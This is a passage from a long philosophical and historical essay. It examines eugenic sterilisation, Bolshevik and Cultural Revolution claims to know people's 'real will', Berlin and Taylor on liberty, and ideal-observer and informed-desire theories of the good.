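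The careful procedure had not protected Buck. Her lawyer had served on the colony's board, and he called no witnesses in her defence. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that she had made normal progress at school. She said she became pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her daughter, the supposed third generation of imbeciles, made her school's honour roll before she died of an illness at eight.

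Thirty-one American states eventually had sterilisation programmes, according to the introduction to *Buck v. Bell* on the educational website Teaching American History. American states sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 under laws in force from 1935 to 1975, although its population in the 1930s was about a twentieth of America's. The Swedish total includes some women who wanted to be sterilised, for medical reasons or to avoid more pregnancies. But consent on paper could mean little when a woman had to agree in order to leave an institution or get an abortion. In 1999 the Swedish parliament voted to compensate victims.

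Nazi Germany passed its own sterilisation law in 1933, after German scientists and officials had visited the United States to learn from its methods. It sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled people in institutions.

### The critics and the end of compulsory sterilisation

Not every expert at the time supported eugenics. *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* (Lockhart and Satya-Murti, 2024) describes two American sceptics, the biologist H. S. Jennings and the psychologist Horace Mann Bond. Bond pointed out in the 1920s that Black army recruits from some northern states had scored higher on intelligence tests than white recruits from some southern ones, which suggested that the tests measured schooling. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) shows that some British geneticists avidly supported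 eugenics, while others opposed it openly or kept out of the argument.

Another objection was that sterilising people with a rare recessive condition would barely reduce the number affected in the next generation. Suppose a condition appears only in people who inherit a particular gene variant from both parents, and this variant makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene. If people mate at random, q² of them have the condition and 2q(1 − q) are healthy carriers. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, q is 0.01, so about one person in fifty is a carrier. Carriers, whom nobody at the time could identify, have 99% of the copies of the variant. If the state sterilised every affected person before they had children, q would fall to q/(1 + q) in the next generation, and the number affected would fall only from 100 per million to 98.

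This was less decisive than it looks, because the same formula gives a fall of about 17% in a single generation if a condition affects one person in a hundred, and some eugenicists believed that feeble-mindedness was that common. The statistician R. A. Fisher defended sterilisation on such grounds in 1924. But the formula applies only if a single gene causes the condition, and the label "feeble-minded" covered a mixture of disabilities, poor schooling and disapproved behaviour.

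Even scientists who refuted the movement's claims often shared its aim. According to Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*, the geneticist Hermann Muller denounced the American sterilisation programmes but still wanted to encourage people of high individual worth to have more children. Another geneticist, J. B. S. Haldane, said that American eugenics had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels. But in *Daedalus* (1923) he had imagined a future in which a small, selected group were the parents of the entire next generation, and had advised readers not to take traditional morals too seriously.

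Others objected mainly to giving officials such power. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, a socialist, attacked eugenics as meddling by a "scientific priestcraft". But he too expected the human race to improve, because he thought women who did not have to marry for money would reject selfish, sickly or disabled men. The Catholic Church went further. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation on the ground that the state has no power over the bodies of innocent people, an objection that did not depend on how heredity worked.

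Descendants of Josiah Wedgwood, the potter who made the anti-slavery medallion, were on both sides of the dispute over eugenics. His great-grandson Leonard Darwin led Britain's main eugenics society from 1911 to 1928. A great-great-grandson, also called Josiah Wedgwood, fought in Parliament against a bill, passed in 1913, that let the authorities confine people they considered feeble-minded. Britain never legalised compulsory sterilisation, and in 1931 the Commons refused even to let a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation.

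The scientific criticisms did not stop sterilisation in the United States. The programmes ended partly because of their association with Nazi Germany, which the Eugenics Archive gives as the reason. That association discredited the word "eugenics" long before the practice ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that eugenics societies changed their names after the war, while several American states continued to sterilise women they called feeble-minded until the 1970s. By then the civil rights movement and campaigns for patients' rights had made the practice harder to defend.

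*What is immoral about eugenics?* (1999) set out to examine the presumption, very common by then, that nobody with any moral sense could favour eugenics. Nazi atrocities are a good reason to be wary of eugenics, but they do not explain why sterilising Carrie Buck was wrong. Someone who rejects sterilisation only because the Nazis practised it has not thought about it much more carefully than someone who accepted it in 1927 because experts recommended it.

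### If the claims about heredity had been true

*Looking into the shadow*, an article on how people invoke eugenics in debates about reproductive technology, groups critics' objections to eugenics into bad science, discriminatory beliefs and coercion. Eugenicists made large scientific errors. They treated poverty, prostitution and low intelligence as traits inherited much like eye colour. They also believed that the population was deteriorating and that sterilising the inmates of institutions would reverse this.

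The value judgement was that the state may permanently injure some people to improve the heredity of everyone else. *Rare disease genomics and justice*, a report of a 2025 workshop, says that eugenics subordinated individuals and families to "some abstract notion of population health". Holmes's opinion makes this judgement easy to consider separately from the factual claims, because he left those to others and said only what would follow if they were true.

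The eugenicists' false beliefs may have caused nearly all the harm. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, warns that false factual beliefs can subvert morality, and argues that philosophers pay too much attention to identifying sound principles and too little to how people form beliefs. Buchanan's earlier paper, *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, used coercive eugenics as its case study. A reader discussing that paper on a University at Buffalo blog in 2020 took it to mean that eugenicists had considered individual rights but discounted them for bad reasons supplied by false experts. If so, their basic values may have been much like those of their critics, and a thin idealisation would have corrected their views.

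This probably describes many ordinary supporters. A voter who believed that civilisation would collapse without sterilisation might support it reluctantly, much as people support quarantine. The question is whether compulsory sterilisation would have been acceptable if that belief had been true.

Huntington's disease provides a partial test, because it is hereditary in the way that eugenicists imagined feeble-mindedness to be. A fault in a single gene causes this fatal brain disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the fault. A blood test can now identify, before they have children, people who will develop the disease. Governments could prevent most cases in future generations by forcibly sterilising everyone who tests positive. Hardly anyone suggests this, and most people would condemn it even if they knew how many cases it would prevent. Genetic counsellors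 generally avoid even advising people whether to have children, partly because of the history of eugenics.

A eugenicist could object that Huntington's disease is too rare to threaten society, whereas Holmes spoke of being "swamped with incompetence". With enough at stake, many people who believe in individual rights would accept some compulsion. But sterilisation needed much more justification than vaccination, to which Holmes compared it. In the case he cited, the man who refused vaccination had faced a five-dollar fine. Vaccination also protects the person who receives it, whereas sterilisation was permanent and did nothing for Buck's health. The vaccination rule applied to nearly every adult in the city, while the Virginia law applied only to people in institutions. Holmes dismissed the complaint about unequal treatment as the "usual last resort" of constitutional arguments.

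It would therefore still matter who bore the burden even if the danger were real. Buchanan and his colleagues, in a book on genetics and justice that Cavaliere quotes, ask who would have benefited from eugenic programmes and who would have borne the burdens. They think the wrong was that the programmes burdened poor and disabled people for benefits that were supposed to go to others, not that a social goal is suspect in itself. *Can we learn from eugenics?* (Wikler 1999) similarly considers four candidates for a wrong inherent in eugenic doctrine and rejects them all. If they are right, it was not necessarily wrong to want healthier future generations. A speaker in the dialogue *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* likewise argues that involuntary sterilisation was evil but that eugenics itself was not. Other philosophers, including Michael Sandel, object to the drive for genetic perfection however people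 pursue it. But this dispute is about the aim of eugenics, and both sides can condemn what Virginia did.

Some people defend compulsion in limited cases. In the Buffalo discussion, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argued that society already makes many decisions for severely cognitively disabled people who cannot give valid consent, and may prevent them from having children too. Another commenter replied that sterilisation damages a healthy body to prevent the birth of a child who might be healthy, and whom relatives or adoptive parents could raise. Kershnar's argument would not justify most of what the states did. Virginia's legislators wrote in their law that many inmates could support themselves outside the institution once sterilised, so they did not assume that these inmates were incapable of running their own lives.

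Better science would have removed much of the case for sterilising people like Buck, but not the belief that they mattered less. A person can know everything about genes and still think that a disabled woman's wish for children counts for little. Cavaliere traces the injustice partly to a shift from judging people's economic worth to judging their moral worth. Lazarus (2026), a psychiatrist, argues that the ranking of human worth has persisted without the false biology that once supported it.

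Abolition and eugenics both had wide support among educated people, much of it sincere, so such support cannot show which reform was right. Holmes supported both. He was an abolitionist as a student and was wounded three times fighting for the Union in the American Civil War.

If Holmes had known the truth about Buck and her daughter, he would have had no grounds for sterilising her, but he could still have approved the operation for someone who really carried a harmful gene. Making his values more consistent would not have stopped him either, because he had risked his own life for the public good and thought he was asking less of others. Changing his mind might have taken a thick idealisation, one that made him more compassionate.

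## Communist revolution and the claim to know people's real will, 1917–1981

Robespierre had admitted that the Jacobins first acted without a correct theory, but the Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that took power in Russia in 1917, believed they had one. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels had written in 1845 that it did not matter what workers currently regarded as their aim, because their position in society would compel them to overthrow capitalism. In 1902 Lenin, who later led the Bolsheviks, added that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions and bargain with employers, so a party of revolutionaries had to bring them socialist ideas from outside. A party that accepted both claims could believe it knew what workers would want if they understood their situation, whatever they said they wanted.

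The workers and peasants soon said they wanted something else. In the November 1917 elections to a Constituent Assembly, the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had more support among peasants. Lenin argued that the interests of the revolution outranked the assembly's formal rights, and the Bolsheviks closed it after one sitting. In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among the revolution's strongest supporters, rose to demand freely elected councils, and the Red Army crushed them. Leon Trotsky, the army's political head, told a Party congress that month that the Party had to keep its dictatorship even when the workers' mood temporarily turned against it.

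### Trotsky and Dewey on ends and means

Trotsky lost the struggle to succeed Lenin, and Joseph Stalin expelled him from the Soviet Union in 1929. From 1936 Soviet prosecutors tried other old Bolsheviks in Moscow on charges of conspiring with him. Public Seminar's *John Dewey's Encounter with Leon Trotsky* (2014) describes how Dewey, the American philosopher, interrupted his scholarly work and went to Mexico, where Trotsky was in exile, to chair an inquiry into the charges. The commission held hearings in April 1937 and cleared him. But some of Trotsky's critics on the left thought Stalin was only doing what the Bolsheviks had done before him. They pointed to Kronstadt, and to a 1919 decree in which Trotsky threatened to hold the relatives of disloyal officers hostage.

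Trotsky answered them in *Their Morals and Ours*, dated 16 February 1938. He argues that everyone who takes a side in a just war already accepts that ends justify means. Supporters of the Spanish Republic wanted it to defeat General Franco, so they had to accept a civil war in which both sides killed civilians and lied. He thinks the oppressed cannot free themselves without violence and lying, so people who condemn these in every case are helping whoever is already in power.

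Trotsky writes that the end also needs justification, and that for a Marxist it is justified if it increases human power over nature and abolishes people's power over one another. He holds that only revolution can achieve this, and that revolutionaries learn how to act from the laws of social development, above all from the class struggle, "this law of all laws". He concludes that whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind is permissible.

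Trotsky therefore rejects methods that set workers against each other, replace their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders, or "attempt to make the masses happy without their participation". He calls it the greatest of crimes to deceive the masses with false trials, as Stalin did. He argues that Stalin's methods could keep a privileged clique in power but never free the workers.

Dewey's *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), first published as *Means and Ends*, also rejects eternal moral truths and the voice of conscience, and holds that only consequences can justify a means. Dewey adds that non-Marxists could accept the liberation of mankind as a moral end.

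Dewey's objection begins with two meanings of "end": the result an action has, and the result a person has in mind, which he calls the end-in-view. A man's idea of a house guides him in building it, but the idea is not the house. Only the actual result can justify what he did. A person's sincere belief that a policy will bring liberation is no evidence of whether it will. Anyone who judges by consequences therefore has to find out what each possible means is likely to produce before deciding which is best.

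Dewey argues that Trotsky deduces class struggle from a law of history instead of judging it by its results. He compares Trotsky to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need for further research. Even if the law were true and determined what would happen, it would not show that the result would be liberation. Dewey does not rule out class struggle as a means, but he points out that there are several ways of waging it, and people can choose among them only by looking at the consequences.

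Novack (1965), a follower of Trotsky, reports that Trotsky wanted to reply but had too much other work. Trotsky could have said that he did consider consequences. For example, he opposed assassinating individual officials in peacetime because theory and experience showed that it did not work. A later article in the socialist journal New Politics finds it unconvincing to accuse him of simply believing that the end justifies the means.

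Trotsky was less careful about his own record. He said that the hostage decree had led to scarcely a single execution, but that this was not the point, and that hundreds of thousands of people would have lived if the revolution had been less generous from the start. He offered no evidence for that number. He also compared the Bolsheviks to a slave who uses violence to break his chains, and asked whether anyone would judge such a slave as they would judge his owner. The comparison is a good defence of the rebels in Saint-Domingue, who were freeing themselves, but it fits the Bolsheviks less well because they claimed to be freeing other people, and the sailors at Kronstadt had asked them to stop.

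Trotsky also explained the loss of popular support. He wrote that the masses show their strong side during revolutions, when they had followed the Bolsheviks, and that their weak side came out later, when they grew tired and narrow and left the Bolsheviks isolated. If workers' support shows their true character and their opposition shows only fatigue, nothing they do can count as evidence that the Party has misjudged them. This makes it hard to meet Dewey's demand that people examine results, because the theory discounts opposition from the workers, who are the best witnesses to whether they have been liberated.

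### The ideals of the Cultural Revolution

Dewey lectured in China from 1919 to 1921, and his best-known Chinese student was the philosopher Hu Shih. In 1950, a year after the Communists won the Chinese civil war, Hu's son in Beijing publicly denounced him as an enemy of the people. Hu, then in New York, said that people under Communist rule had no freedom of silence, because they had to declare their loyalty. The son killed himself in 1957, after the Party turned on him too.

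The Party's chairman, Mao Zedong, launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Like Trotsky, he feared that officials were becoming a new privileged class, as he believed they had in the Soviet Union. He also wanted to recover authority he had lost after the Great Leap Forward, an attempt at rapid industrialisation that caused a famine that killed tens of millions.

On 8 August 1966 the Central Committee published sixteen points to guide the Cultural Revolution, which it said should touch people to their very souls. The masses had to liberate themselves, and nobody could do it for them. They would criticise officials, reform education, and elect their own committees on the model of the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government of 1871. The Committee wanted people to settle debates by reasoning, not force, and to protect minorities because they were sometimes right.

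Many people would endorse most of these ideals on reflection. But the same document told readers not to fear disorder, since a revolution could not be gentle, and to hit hard at "rightists" who opposed the Party and socialism. It protected a minority among the people but not the people's enemies, and it gave anyone accused of being an enemy no fair way to prove otherwise. Robespierre had made much the same distinction when he said that only republicans were citizens.

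### How students came to attack teachers and parents

Children in the early 1960s learned a song in which their mother and father were dear but Chairman Mao was dearer. In June 1966 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, told readers to sweep away "monsters and demons", and schools stopped teaching so that students could take part in the movement. The students first wrote posters accusing their teachers of bourgeois ideas. Some formed groups called Red Guards, and on 1 August Mao wrote to one group that it was right to rebel against reactionaries.

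Four days later, students at a girls' school in Beijing attacked Bian Zhongyun, its fifty-year-old deputy head. They had already beaten her in June, and she had asked the authorities in writing for protection, without success. This time they beat her for hours, some using sticks with nails in them. She died, and nobody was punished. On 18 August Mao reviewed a million people in Tiananmen Square, where Song Binbin, a student leader from the same school, pinned a Red Guard armband on him. When she told him that her name meant "refined", he suggested she should be martial.

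Later that month the authorities forbade the police to suppress the student movement. By the official count, Red Guards and others killed 1,772 people in Beijing in August and September. At each stage, students could see that the authorities praised more militant action and did not punish excesses.

The students also had to worry about their own position. The Party had given every family a class label, which children inherited. According to a couplet popular in 1966, a hero's son was a real man and a reactionary's son a bastard. Students with bad labels could be victims themselves, so they had strong reasons to show that they had broken with their families. Yu Luoke, a young worker from a family with a bad label, used the Party's professed principles to argue that a person's birth shows nothing about their loyalty, in an essay that circulated widely in early 1967. The authorities arrested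 him in 1968 and executed him in 1970, when he was twenty-seven.

In February 1970 Fang Zhongmou, a hospital worker in Anhui province, criticised the cult of Mao during an argument at home. Her sixteen-year-old son, Zhang Hongbing, wrote a letter denouncing her and called for her to be shot. Her husband reported her too. The authorities executed her two months later. Zhang recalled long afterwards that during the argument she had stopped looking like his mother and seemed like a monster. A court cleared her name in 1980.

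### Conviction, fear and ambition

Zhang has said he acted from sincere conviction. Many other former Red Guards have also said they believed they were defending the revolution, and some of what they did is hard to explain otherwise. But Zhang had grown up hearing only one side and had learned to treat any doubt as a sign of an enemy. His conviction was not yet reflective endorsement, because he had no safe way to consider whether his mother might be right.

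Fear could produce the same behaviour in someone with no such conviction. Chen Xiaolu led the students at a Beijing school and then headed the committee that ran it. In a 2013 apology, he wrote that he had eagerly organised sessions at which students denounced the school's leaders, and that he had later lacked the courage to stop the persecution because he feared being accused of opposing the Cultural Revolution. His motives seem to have changed, although someone watching him might not have noticed.

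Ambition also played a role, and it predated the violence. The political scientist Susan Shirk interviewed people who had attended urban high schools in China before 1966. University places and good jobs depended partly on political virtue, so students had to compete to display it, and they came to distrust classmates who seemed too keen. Shirk called this kind of system a virtuocracy. It makes sincerity hard to recognise, because ambitious students will imitate whatever sincere students do. If sincere students criticise a teacher mildly, ambitious ones can stand out by criticising her harshly, and anyone who then stays silent looks suspicious.

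Scholars disagree about how much these motives mattered. Anita Chan, Stanley Rosen and Jonathan Unger found that in Guangzhou the rival Red Guard factions roughly followed the lines of competition for university places, with officials' children on one side and many children of educated middle-class families on the other. Andrew Walder found that at universities in Beijing, students from similar backgrounds ended up in opposing factions because they had responded differently to confusing events in the first weeks. They kept fighting partly because the losers could expect persecution. If Walder is right, people may have worked out many of their convictions after choosing a side.

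How people acted when the risks and rewards changed is better evidence of their motives. In September 1971 Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor and the chief promoter of his cult, died in a plane crash while fleeing China. The Party then said he had plotted to kill Mao, and many people later dated their loss of faith to this news. Others had already lost faith after Mao began sending millions of former Red Guards to villages in 1968, where they found the peasants much poorer than they had expected. In April 1976, while Mao was still alive, huge crowds gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn the premier, Zhou Enlai, and some of them put up poems attacking Mao's closest allies. They risked prison by doing this, so their opposition was probably sincere.

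### The number of deaths

Walder used published histories of more than 2,000 counties and cities to estimate that the Cultural Revolution caused between 1.1 and 1.6 million deaths from 1966 to 1971. An earlier study by Walder and Yang Su put the number killed in the countryside at between 750,000 and 1.5 million. The ranges are wide because the local officials who compiled these histories often left deaths out, and the researchers had to estimate how many. The figure of twenty million that also circulates comes from a speech attributed to a Party leader, and no published count supports it.

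The students who killed teachers in 1966, though the best-known perpetrators, caused a small share of these deaths. Walder found that the authorities killed most of the victims, as soldiers and new local governments restored order and hunted for hidden enemies. In Dao county in Hunan, local officials and militia organised the killing of more than 4,000 people in about two months in 1967. Most of the victims were former landlords and rich peasants or members of their families, including small children. Su found no central order for such massacres. He argued that local leaders stood to advance their careers by showing zeal and feared seeming soft on enemies.

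The belief that the Party knew the people's real interests partly explains this. It helped to create a category of people whose objections did not count, and it left nobody in a position to defend them. But a militiaman in Hunan may have known little of the theory and wanted only to stay in the village leader's favour or take a neighbour's property.

### Repudiation and apology

Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his colleagues had arrested his closest allies. In June 1981 the Central Committee adopted a resolution on the Party's history, in which it blamed the Cultural Revolution for the heaviest losses since the founding of the People's Republic. The Committee held that Mao had confused the people with their enemies, and that a movement supposed to rely directly on the masses had been cut off from them. It still rated his achievements above his mistakes.

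The leaders who made this admission had not reached it through disinterested reflection. Mao had purged Deng Xiaoping, who supervised the drafting, twice in ten years, and Deng's eldest son was paralysed after falling from a building where Red Guards were holding him. About 4,000 officials discussed a draft in 1980, and some wanted a harsher judgement of Mao. Deng resisted because the Party's claim to rule depended on Mao's reputation. The public had no vote on the resolution, and not everyone outside the Party leadership was persuaded by it. Dongping Han, who grew up in a village in Shandong, has argued that schools and farming improved there during the Cultural Revolution and that villagers became bolder in challenging officials.

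The later apologies were more personal. Zhang Hongbing apologised publicly to his mother in 2013 and asked others to learn from what he had done. In 2014 Song Binbin returned to her old school and apologised for failing to protect Bian Zhongyun and other staff, but denied taking part in the beating. Bian's widower, Wang Jingyao, who had photographed his wife's body and kept her bloodstained clothes, rejected the apology as insincere.

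People who apologised in their sixties had little to gain by it and had had more than forty years to think. Zhang's story made him look worse, which is a reason to believe him. But those who came forward were a tiny proportion of the former Red Guards, and others have stayed silent or look back on their youth with pride. The apologies show that some sincere participants could not endorse their actions once they could think freely about them, but not what the whole generation would conclude.

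### Berlin's argument about the real self

Isaiah Berlin, who saw the Russian Revolution as a child, explained in a 1958 Oxford lecture how the language of freedom could come to justify oppression. He distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines negative liberty as the absence of obstacles and constraints, and positive liberty as acting so as to take control of one's life and realise one's fundamental purposes. A smoker whom nobody stops from smoking has negative liberty in this respect, but he may lack positive liberty if he hates the habit and cannot give it up.

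Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* starts from the harmless wish to be one's own master. People who struggle with their passions come to think of themselves as divided into a higher self, which is rational and plans for the long run, and a lower self, which is impulsive and needs discipline. Berlin's opponents call the higher self the real self.

In the next step, somebody identifies the real self with something larger than the individual, such as a state, a class or "the march of history itself". If a worker's real self is the working class, and the Party knows what the working class wants, then the Party knows what the worker really wants, and any objection he makes comes only from his lower self.

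Berlin allows that it is sometimes right to force people to do what they would choose if they were better informed, for instance to protect public health. Someone who argues this way admits to using force. Berlin objects to the further claim that people have already chosen what others impose on them, and so are not being forced at all. This claim equates what a person would choose "if he were something he is not" with what that person actually chooses, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation".

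Berlin connects the claim to know people's real will to a belief that all rational aims must fit together. If every real question has one true answer, and fully rational people would all accept it, then a correct plan for society cannot conflict with anyone's real will. Followers of Marx added that history has necessary laws, and that a rational person does not wish necessary things to be otherwise. Trotsky similarly praised his followers for learning to subordinate their desires to the laws of history. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin named the Soviet Union as a state that seemed to treat control as unimportant so long as it came from the people or their representatives.

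Berlin's argument fits some parts of the Cultural Revolution better than others. It describes the "struggle sessions" well, because the crowd wanted the accused to confess and agree that the accusations were just. Mao had long compared correcting errors to curing an illness in order to save the patient. The argument describes the killings in Dao county less well, because the killers did not count their victims among "the people". They had no need to appeal to the victims' real will, and did not claim that the children of landlords really wanted to die.

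### Charles Taylor's reply

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher and former student of Berlin's, replied in 1979 with the essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985 reprint). He complains that critics of positive freedom usually have in mind an extreme theory of the kind behind official communism. He wants to defend a more modest theory, according to which people can be mistaken about their own purposes.

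Askland reconstructs and criticises Taylor's argument in *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*. The argument begins with the fact that people judge their own desires. A man may find that spite keeps ruining a friendship he values. Although the spite is his own feeling, he could lose it without losing any part of himself, so he can see it as an obstacle to what he wants. If people can recognise some of their desires as obstacles, there may be others they have failed to recognise. Taylor concludes that a person cannot, in principle, be the final authority on what he really wants. He asks how anyone could be incapable of error about this unless there were nothing to be right or wrong about.

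Taylor also argues that freedom cannot be measured simply by counting obstacles. He notes that communist Albania had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than Britain. Albanians may therefore have faced fewer restrictions in a typical day, but nobody would call them freer, because worship matters more to people than crossing a junction without stopping. So even a defender of negative liberty has to judge which purposes are important.

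Taylor seems right that people can be wrong about their purposes. Zhang Hongbing was wrong about his, if his later judgement is correct. In 1970 someone, perhaps his mother, could have truthfully told him that he would regret the letter for the rest of his life. But the Red Guards made a similar claim about the people they denounced, so the claim needs evidence in each case. Taylor denied that any official body could have a doctrine or technique for putting people on the right path, because people differ in what would fulfil them. A close friend may know better than you do what you want, but this gives little support to a government's claim to know it, because its officials don't know you personally.

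Askland thinks that Taylor blurs the difference between personal and political freedom. A voter may feel that her vote is futile, or may be gripped by a fear from childhood. Either can limit her personal freedom, but it would be strange to conclude that she therefore lacks the right to vote. On Askland's view, someone can hold a negative theory of political freedom and still believe that people often deceive themselves. This distinction seems sensible, especially when the people judging whether a citizen is deceiving herself are the ones she wants to vote against.

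### Why a theory of the good is not a licence

Another reply to Berlin doesn't require any change to theories of idealised wanting. Even if the good for a person is what her idealised self would want, it doesn't follow that anyone else may impose it on her. They would also have to know what her idealised self would want, show that force will achieve it, which is the kind of evidence Dewey asked for, and have a reason to think they are entitled to use force even if it would work. Her idealised self might want her to learn from her own mistakes, or might value a friendship only if she chose it freely.

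Berlin allows for this reply by distinguishing the claim to know what is good for someone from the claim that she has already chosen it. An idealising subjectivist need only make the first claim. But subjectivists recommend their theory partly because it bases a person's good on her own point of view rather than on values foreign to her. The more they insist that the idealised self's wishes are truly hers, the easier it becomes for others to say they are only doing what she wants when they override her.

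The reply also does not show that coercion is always wrong. Governments vaccinate and educate children who object, and they would be negligent to wait for every adult to agree before acting against a dangerous epidemic. Berlin advises that we still call this coercion. Officials who admit that they are forcing people have to explain why it is worth it, and can find out later that it was not. They have no reason to ask whether it is worth it if they believe that people's real selves have consented.

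This does not help when a government changes people until they agree. Berlin noted that if freedom is only the ability to do as one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want the life he had designed for them. The Chinese Communists had tried something like this well before 1966. In 1954 and 1955 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed forty people in Hong Kong who had been through "thought reform" in Chinese prisons or universities. The programme consisted of confession, criticism and study under intense pressure. Some had believed in their own guilt during the programme, but few still accepted the Party's view of them after they had been free for a time. But the fifteen Chinese among them had chosen to leave the country, so they were less likely than those who stayed to have been won over.

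## Theories of ideal judgement and the coherent villain, 1952–2010

People who went through thought reform in China studied, examined themselves and changed their minds, but few outsiders would say that their judgement improved. Any theory that ties goodness to idealised judgement has to explain which changes of mind are improvements. Between 1952 and 1994, five philosophers proposed answers precise enough to test. Their theories later had most difficulty with an imaginary emperor who knows everything, never contradicts himself and wants other people to suffer.

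### Firth's ideal observer

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgement partly by how an informed and impartial spectator would feel. The American philosopher Roderick Firth turned this idea into a definition in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, published in March 1952. On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way under particular conditions. For Firth, such a claim can be true even if no ideal observer exists, much as sugar that never touches water is still soluble because it would dissolve if it did.

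A summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists the qualities of Firth's ideal observer as omniscience about nonmoral facts, omnipercipience, disinterestedness, dispassionateness, consistency and normality in all other respects. An omnipercipient observer can vividly picture every fact at once, including what a famine is like for each person in it. A disinterested one has no stake in what happens to any particular person. Firth reached this list by asking what people already consider faults in someone judging a moral question. For example, they discount the opinion of a man who has not heard the evidence or who is the brother of the accused.

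The restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular. If the observer also knew every moral fact, Firth would be saying that an act is right when someone who knows it is right approves of it. Requiring the observer to be good would also make the definition circular.

The definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so an act is not right if even one of them would react differently. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, doubted that they would all agree. In the 1940s he had studied the ethics of the Hopi people in Arizona, whose children sometimes tied captured birds to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. The adults he asked did not object. He looked for a belief that would explain this, such as the belief that birds feel no pain, but could not find one. If no such belief existed, the Hopi and their critics agreed on the facts but disagreed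 about cruelty to animals. Michele Moody-Adams later replied that a few interviews cannot show that two groups see an act in the same way. Her caution seems justified, but Brandt at least had evidence about real people, which is rare in this literature.

### Rawls's reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method of justifying moral views rather than a definition of rightness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, people begin with considered judgements, made in circumstances suitable for moral thought, and then look for general principles that fit them. Rawls left out judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

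Suppose a woman believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that a man should miss a lunch appointment to take an injured child to hospital. She will probably amend the principle. In other cases she may keep a principle and give up a judgement. She keeps adjusting both until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version, she must also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

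Rawls did not claim that reaching equilibrium makes a view true, and he left open whether everyone would reach the same one. But if the method is the best way to justify moral views, it matters which views it can justify. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method is hard to do without because nobody has derived moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves people little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgement. Knight defends a wide, radical and fallible version of the method. Someone who uses it should be ready to change her views a great deal and should not assume that she has finished.

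### Brandt, Railton and Michael Smith on informed desire

The other theories in this group start from what people want. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind at the right moments. A man who went hungry as a child might stop hoarding food if he kept reminding himself that his cupboards were full. Brandt kept this idealisation close to minimal by excluding praise, blame, reward and punishment, because he wanted only facts and logic to change the person's desires.

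Peter Railton gave the theory a different form in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton held that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of him, who made no errors of reasoning, would want his actual self to want. The idealised person is an adviser rather than a model to copy. A Lonnie who knew everything would have no wish to see a doctor, but he would want the real Lonnie to see one.

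Railton kept morality separate from this account of a person's good. He held that the right act is the one that would be rational from a social point of view, which gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. A cruel man's adviser therefore does not determine what is right. Railton accepted that, on this view, a man who did not care about other people might have no reason to do what is right.

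In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes trying to fit her desires into a coherent and unified set. Smith added that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances, so he had to claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in those circumstances. If they would not, then on his account nobody has reasons of this kind, and ordinary moral claims are false.

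### Whether one mind can compare many lives

Full-information theories assume that one person could know what many different lives are like and then choose between them. David Sobel, who later defended idealisation against Enoch, attacked this assumption in 1994. One of his examples is life in an Amish community. Part of the experience of that life may be not knowing the alternatives well. A woman who milks the cows while remembering the concert halls where she played the piano is not having the experience she is supposed to assess.

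Sobel considered letting the idealised person live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But her reactions might depend on the order of the lives, and nobody knows how a mind would respond to remembering thousands of them at once. She might find any ordinary human life as limited as we would find life after a severe brain injury, and Sobel pointed out that this person might then think her actual self would be better off dead. She would be recommending something most people would find intolerable, but her advice might show only that she had lost touch with the person she was advising.

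Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A man without religious feeling can read every book about prayer and still not know what a nun finds in it. His idealised self will not appreciate her life either if it keeps his present character. If it takes on her character instead, he may reasonably ask why he should care what someone so different from him wants for him.

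These objections are strong against theories that demand complete information, but weaker against a modest theory that asks only for the experience a particular choice requires. Someone who has worked as both a nurse and a teacher, for example, can sensibly compare the two jobs. But the modest theorist still has to say how much experience is enough and in what order it should come. Joe Carlsmith later made the problem of choosing among such idealising processes central to his criticism of idealising subjectivism.

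### Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula

Sobel and Rosati doubted that anyone could go through the idealisation. Allan Gibbard asked what would happen if someone did and came out cruel. He raised the question in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), which discusses the lectures of Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant who argued that anyone who values anything is committed to morality.

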